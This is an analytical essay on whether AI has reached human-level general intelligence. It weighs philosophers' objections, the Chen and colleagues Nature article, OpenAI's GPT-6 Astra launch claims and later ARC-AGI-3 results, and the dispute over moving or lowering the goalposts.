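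The reply about falsehoods leaves out a difference between how people and models make mistakes. One commenter notes that a philosophy professor can say roughly which of her answers might be wrong. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus's response in *Nature*, cites an experiment in which people and models judged the reliability of news sources. They often reached the same verdicts, but where the evidence was thin, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while models gave confident answers. Knowing when one might be wrong is an ability, and a list of abilities should include it.

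### Whether behaviour is enough

Several critics reject the first two steps of the argument. They think a system with no intelligence can give the right answers.

Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, compares AI with stage magic. We know a conjuror isn't doing real magic, however good the trick, because we know he uses ordinary methods. Feser says computers likewise respond only to the physical form of words, not to their meaning, so they can only simulate intelligence. He also calls the definition circular, because a "cognitive" task seems to mean one that requires intelligence.

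The charge of circularity is fair, and a list of tasks would fix the problem. The analogy with magic will convince only people who already believe that intelligence requires something no computer can have. Feser argues for that belief elsewhere, but Chen and colleagues reject it. A reader of Feser's blog makes the more practical point that a computer able to do every human job would have the same enormous consequences whether its intelligence was real or simulated. Another reader asks Feser to name a task computers will never be able to do. Unless one exists, his objection doesn't affect a ranking by capability.

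Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, gives the example of a giant look-up table that stores a suitable reply to every possible message. It converses perfectly, but nobody would call it intelligent. The example shows that behaviour can't guarantee intelligence, but it has little to do with any real machine. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰⁰ possible strings of 50 words, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin knows that the table couldn't exist, but he replies that language models prove an unintelligent system with good outputs can be much smaller. This reply assumes the models are unintelligent, which is what he needs to show.

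*AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), a letter in *Nature*, argued that people and language models are not comparable black boxes. It held that we credit people with intelligence because we have no other explanation of what they do, whereas we know that engineers trained language models to predict the next piece of text. Vannacci would accept that a machine was intelligent only if its known mechanism couldn't fully account for its behaviour.

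No computer program could meet that condition, because a program's mechanism always accounts for its behaviour. People might fail it too, if neuroscientists ever fully explained the brain. We also can't infer much about what a model can do from how engineers trained it. For example, nobody who knew only that a model predicts text could have worked out which mathematical problems it would solve.

*The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) gives a better reason to distrust behaviour. Developers design language models to produce text that looks like the work of a thinking person, so treating such text as evidence of thought is circular. This is a good reason to discount fluent conversation, but a much weaker reason to discount a program that runs or a proof that a computer has checked. Salvaggio himself says that a machine that behaves as if it can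 code is hard to distinguish from one that can.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also object that Chen and colleagues rely on behaviour instead of the processes behind it. Yet the "widely cited formal definition" they prefer, Legg and Hutter's, counts only the reward an agent earns, not how it earns it. Their other objection, that success on benchmarks is poor evidence of flexibility in the real world, is more persuasive, though some of their examples have aged badly. For instance, they wrote before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that AI's mathematical results were mostly searching and recombining existing techniques.

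### Why a medal shows more about a person than about a model

Chen and colleagues say we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than models have already provided. That is true, but we have a good reason for it.

Human abilities correlate. If two of them correlate at 0.5, someone at the 99th percentile in the first will on average be at about the 88th percentile in the second. So when a teenager wins a medal in mathematics, we can reasonably assume that she can also plan a trip or learn a card game. We can't assume the same about a model, because the correlations among people don't apply to it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, was far better than average at contest mathematics but worse than most people at Chollet's grid puzzles. A judge may therefore have to test a machine directly for abilities that can be taken for granted in a person, and asking for this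 extra evidence isn't necessarily bias.

The evidence also has to come from one system. In *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, another philosophers' discussion, published on Leiter Reports, a contributor asks what "it" refers to when people ask whether it is intelligent. GPT-4.5 did well in the Turing test, but other models won the olympiad medals, so these results don't show that any single system has both abilities.

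With these gaps filled in as charitably as possible, the claim looks like this:

| Choice | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Which people | individuals whom we already credit with general intelligence, and experts for the second tier |
| Which abilities | mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative tasks, but not movement or setting one's own goals |
| Which test conditions | published results from several models, with no common test |
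| Which rule of combination | "sufficient" breadth and depth, without weights or a threshold |
| What follows | by early 2026, language models were competent at a very wide range of tasks involving text; their rank among people remains open |

This is enough for AGI in the older sense of the term, which requires a wide range of abilities but no particular level. Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence *is* here*, called the *Nature* article excellent but made the similarly limited claim that jagged expert-level competence had arrived and full AGI had not. The headline's "human-level" is harder to justify. *Turing cycles*, a short blog post on the article, calls human-level intelligence a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer to the headline's question is yes in one sense and no in another.

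### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president, told journalists he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. He left users to decide whether Astra qualified, then ended the briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". A few days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Both companies profit from excitement about AI, which is a reason to ask for evidence but doesn't show that the claim is false.

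Brockman said little that anyone could check. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026), Siegler reports that Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman said that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently said much the same, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

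OpenAI's charter does set a standard of outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Astra has no body, so it would have to meet that standard without doing any physical work. If physical work accounted for 40% of the total by value, Astra would have to outperform people at more than five-sixths of the rest. OpenAI has also defined AGI as systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, responded by asking which humans, smarter at what, and using which tools.

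### Astra's results

A week after the launch, the AGI Society compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed for general intelligence. These are some of the scores, as OpenAI reported them:

| Benchmark | Score |
|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 57.9% |
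| AutomationBench | 41.4% |

The Next Web (2026) reports that some of these scores were much higher than those of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Terminal-Bench score rose from 37.3% to 57.9%, and the FrontierMath Tier 4 score rose from 83.0% to 97.6%.

None of the scores in the table is a percentile, so most of them don't show where Astra ranks among people. The mathematics score is easier to interpret, because hardly anyone could solve most of those problems. Even without a human baseline, a system that fails more than half the tasks on AutomationBench has not shown that it can replace people at that kind of work.

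Astra had no results for some of the older proposals. The AGI Society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers can't explain. It is reasonable to expect a newer model to do at least as well, but training a model to be more honest about being a machine might make it worse at the imitation game. Another proposal, Steve Wozniak's coffee test, requires a machine to walk into an unfamiliar house and make coffee, which Astra can't attempt without a robot.

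Within days of Astra's launch, OpenAI announced the week's most impressive result, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The AGI Society notes that a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. If "AI" in the claim means everything OpenAI runs, the proof counts, but then the right comparison is with other organisations. If it means Astra, the proof shows only that Astra can help to formalise and verify difficult mathematics.

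The Next Web reports that *Fortune* compared archived copies of the launch page and found that OpenAI had changed five of the numbers. Astra's listed hallucination rate, the share of answers in which it made something up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The FrontierMath score listed for a rival model fell by nearly ten points. Anyone judging an announcement should keep a dated copy of the evidence.

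### What supporters and critics made of it

OpenAI's strongest evidence was Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, though Astra achieved this only in the more favourable of two harnesses. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calling Astra the best model the organisation had ever tested. But ARC Prize said it was not claiming Astra was AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". A system could learn small games very well and still be unable to manage a building site.

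Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said he was confident that people could find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, and tying shoelaces is a likely example. But one such failure would disqualify Astra only under the strict definition, by which a human-level AI must match people at everything. Gary Marcus answered Huang with a more forgiving standard, which requires an AI to do eight of the ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage published in 2024.

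Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, was doubtful. He told Musser that Astra only did things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. But Goertzel has been an AI researcher for decades, so a system that does much of what he can do, and does it faster, is well above the median adult at those tasks. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objected that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to read the whole internet first. His objection is about how efficiently a system learns, and it would apply equally to a model that could do every job.

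The most consistent supporter may be Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks AGI arrived years before Astra. He and Peter Norvig said so in 2023, arguing that language models could already do things nobody had directly trained them to do. He treats generality and level of ability as separate questions, so he can call a barely articulate model general without claiming it matches people. By his definition, Huang was right that AGI had arrived but wrong to connect its arrival with Astra.

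By other definitions, the answer was still no at the start of the year. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd checked four of the best-known definitions, those of Google DeepMind, Hendrycks and colleagues, Hinton, and OpenAI's charter, and found that models met none of them, partly because they were worse than almost anyone at projects lasting more than a couple of days. That gap had narrowed by November, when METR found that the best models could complete some software tasks that take a person a working week. Todd's test for OpenAI's definition is whether you would rather hire the AI than a person for almost any job, and no result published with Astra comes close to showing that you would.

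| Choice | Brockman and Huang | The most favourable reading |
|---|---|---|
| Which people | not stated | workers in general, as in OpenAI's charter |
| Which abilities | not stated | most economically valuable work |
| Which test conditions | not stated | OpenAI's published scores, with the harness that suits Astra best |
| Which rule of combination | not stated | better than people at more than half of all work by value |
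| What follows | nothing that anyone can check | Astra was far above most people at mathematics and used fewer actions than typical players in unfamiliar games; nobody had shown that it outperformed people at most paid work |

### What later models changed

Astra's lead on ARC-AGI-3 didn't last. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon the next day, and 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 a week later. If Astra's score had made it AGI, at least three companies would have had AGI by mid-November. Yet later that month Shane Legg of Google DeepMind gave even minimal AGI only a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, so he evidently doesn't think his own company's 99% shows that AGI has arrived.

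Smaller models' scores show how little the earlier puzzles in the series had in common with the new games. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 89% on the original ARC puzzles and 2.82% on the new games, ARC-AGI-3. A year or two earlier, someone might have called the 89% score human-level reasoning.

Brockman and Huang's September claim was about Astra, so the November results can't make it true in retrospect. But the results make it harder to dismiss the claim as an exaggeration about one unusual model, since several companies can now build systems that learn these games as well as people do. Even if one of the new models scored perfectly on the games, it would still have to be compared with workers across a wide range of jobs to learn whether it meets the charter's definition.

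### Moving the goalposts and lowering them

People who defend such announcements often accuse sceptics of *moving the goalposts*, which means raising the standard after a system has met it. Musser describes how researchers used to redraw the boundary between people and machines whenever a program crossed it, as happened with chess and Go. In the Leiter Reports discussion, one contributor wrote in early 2026 that there was no evidence that language models could produce original proofs, and no reason to expect any. AI has since produced such proofs. He would be moving the goalposts if he now said that original proofs had never been a sign of intelligence.

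The opposite error is to lower the standard until an existing system meets it. OpenAI's charter set a standard that outsiders could try to test. In September Brockman said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but he named no test, and he called it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". If a feeling is enough, no result could count against the claim. Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse Chen and colleagues of lowering the standard, but the history of the term only partly supports this. Gubrud's original definition required a system that could replace people in essentially any industrial or military operation, which is far more than Chen and colleagues ask. But Goertzel's definition asked for less than theirs, since it required breadth without any particular level of ability.

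The two errors are equally bad, because both involve choosing a conclusion first and then picking a standard to fit it. They can also lead people to ignore warnings about what more capable systems could do. Todd worries that this will happen if people call today's systems AGI while life goes on much as before. People who keep raising the bar may ignore the same warnings because real AI always seems one more test away.

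Changing the standard is sometimes reasonable. Many people once thought that playing chess well required general intelligence. Deep Blue showed that it didn't, so it made sense to stop using chess as a test. ARC Prize also replaces its puzzles when models master them, but it had said beforehand that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. A critic like Maudlin, who rejects the Turing test on principle, isn't changing his standard if he remains unconvinced when a model passes it.

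You can tell a fair revision from an unfair one by checking what the person said before the result came in and whether they apply the new standard to every system. Someone who thinks that scoring 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 made Astra an AGI should be able to say what score would have been too low, and whether Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 97.72%, is also an AGI.
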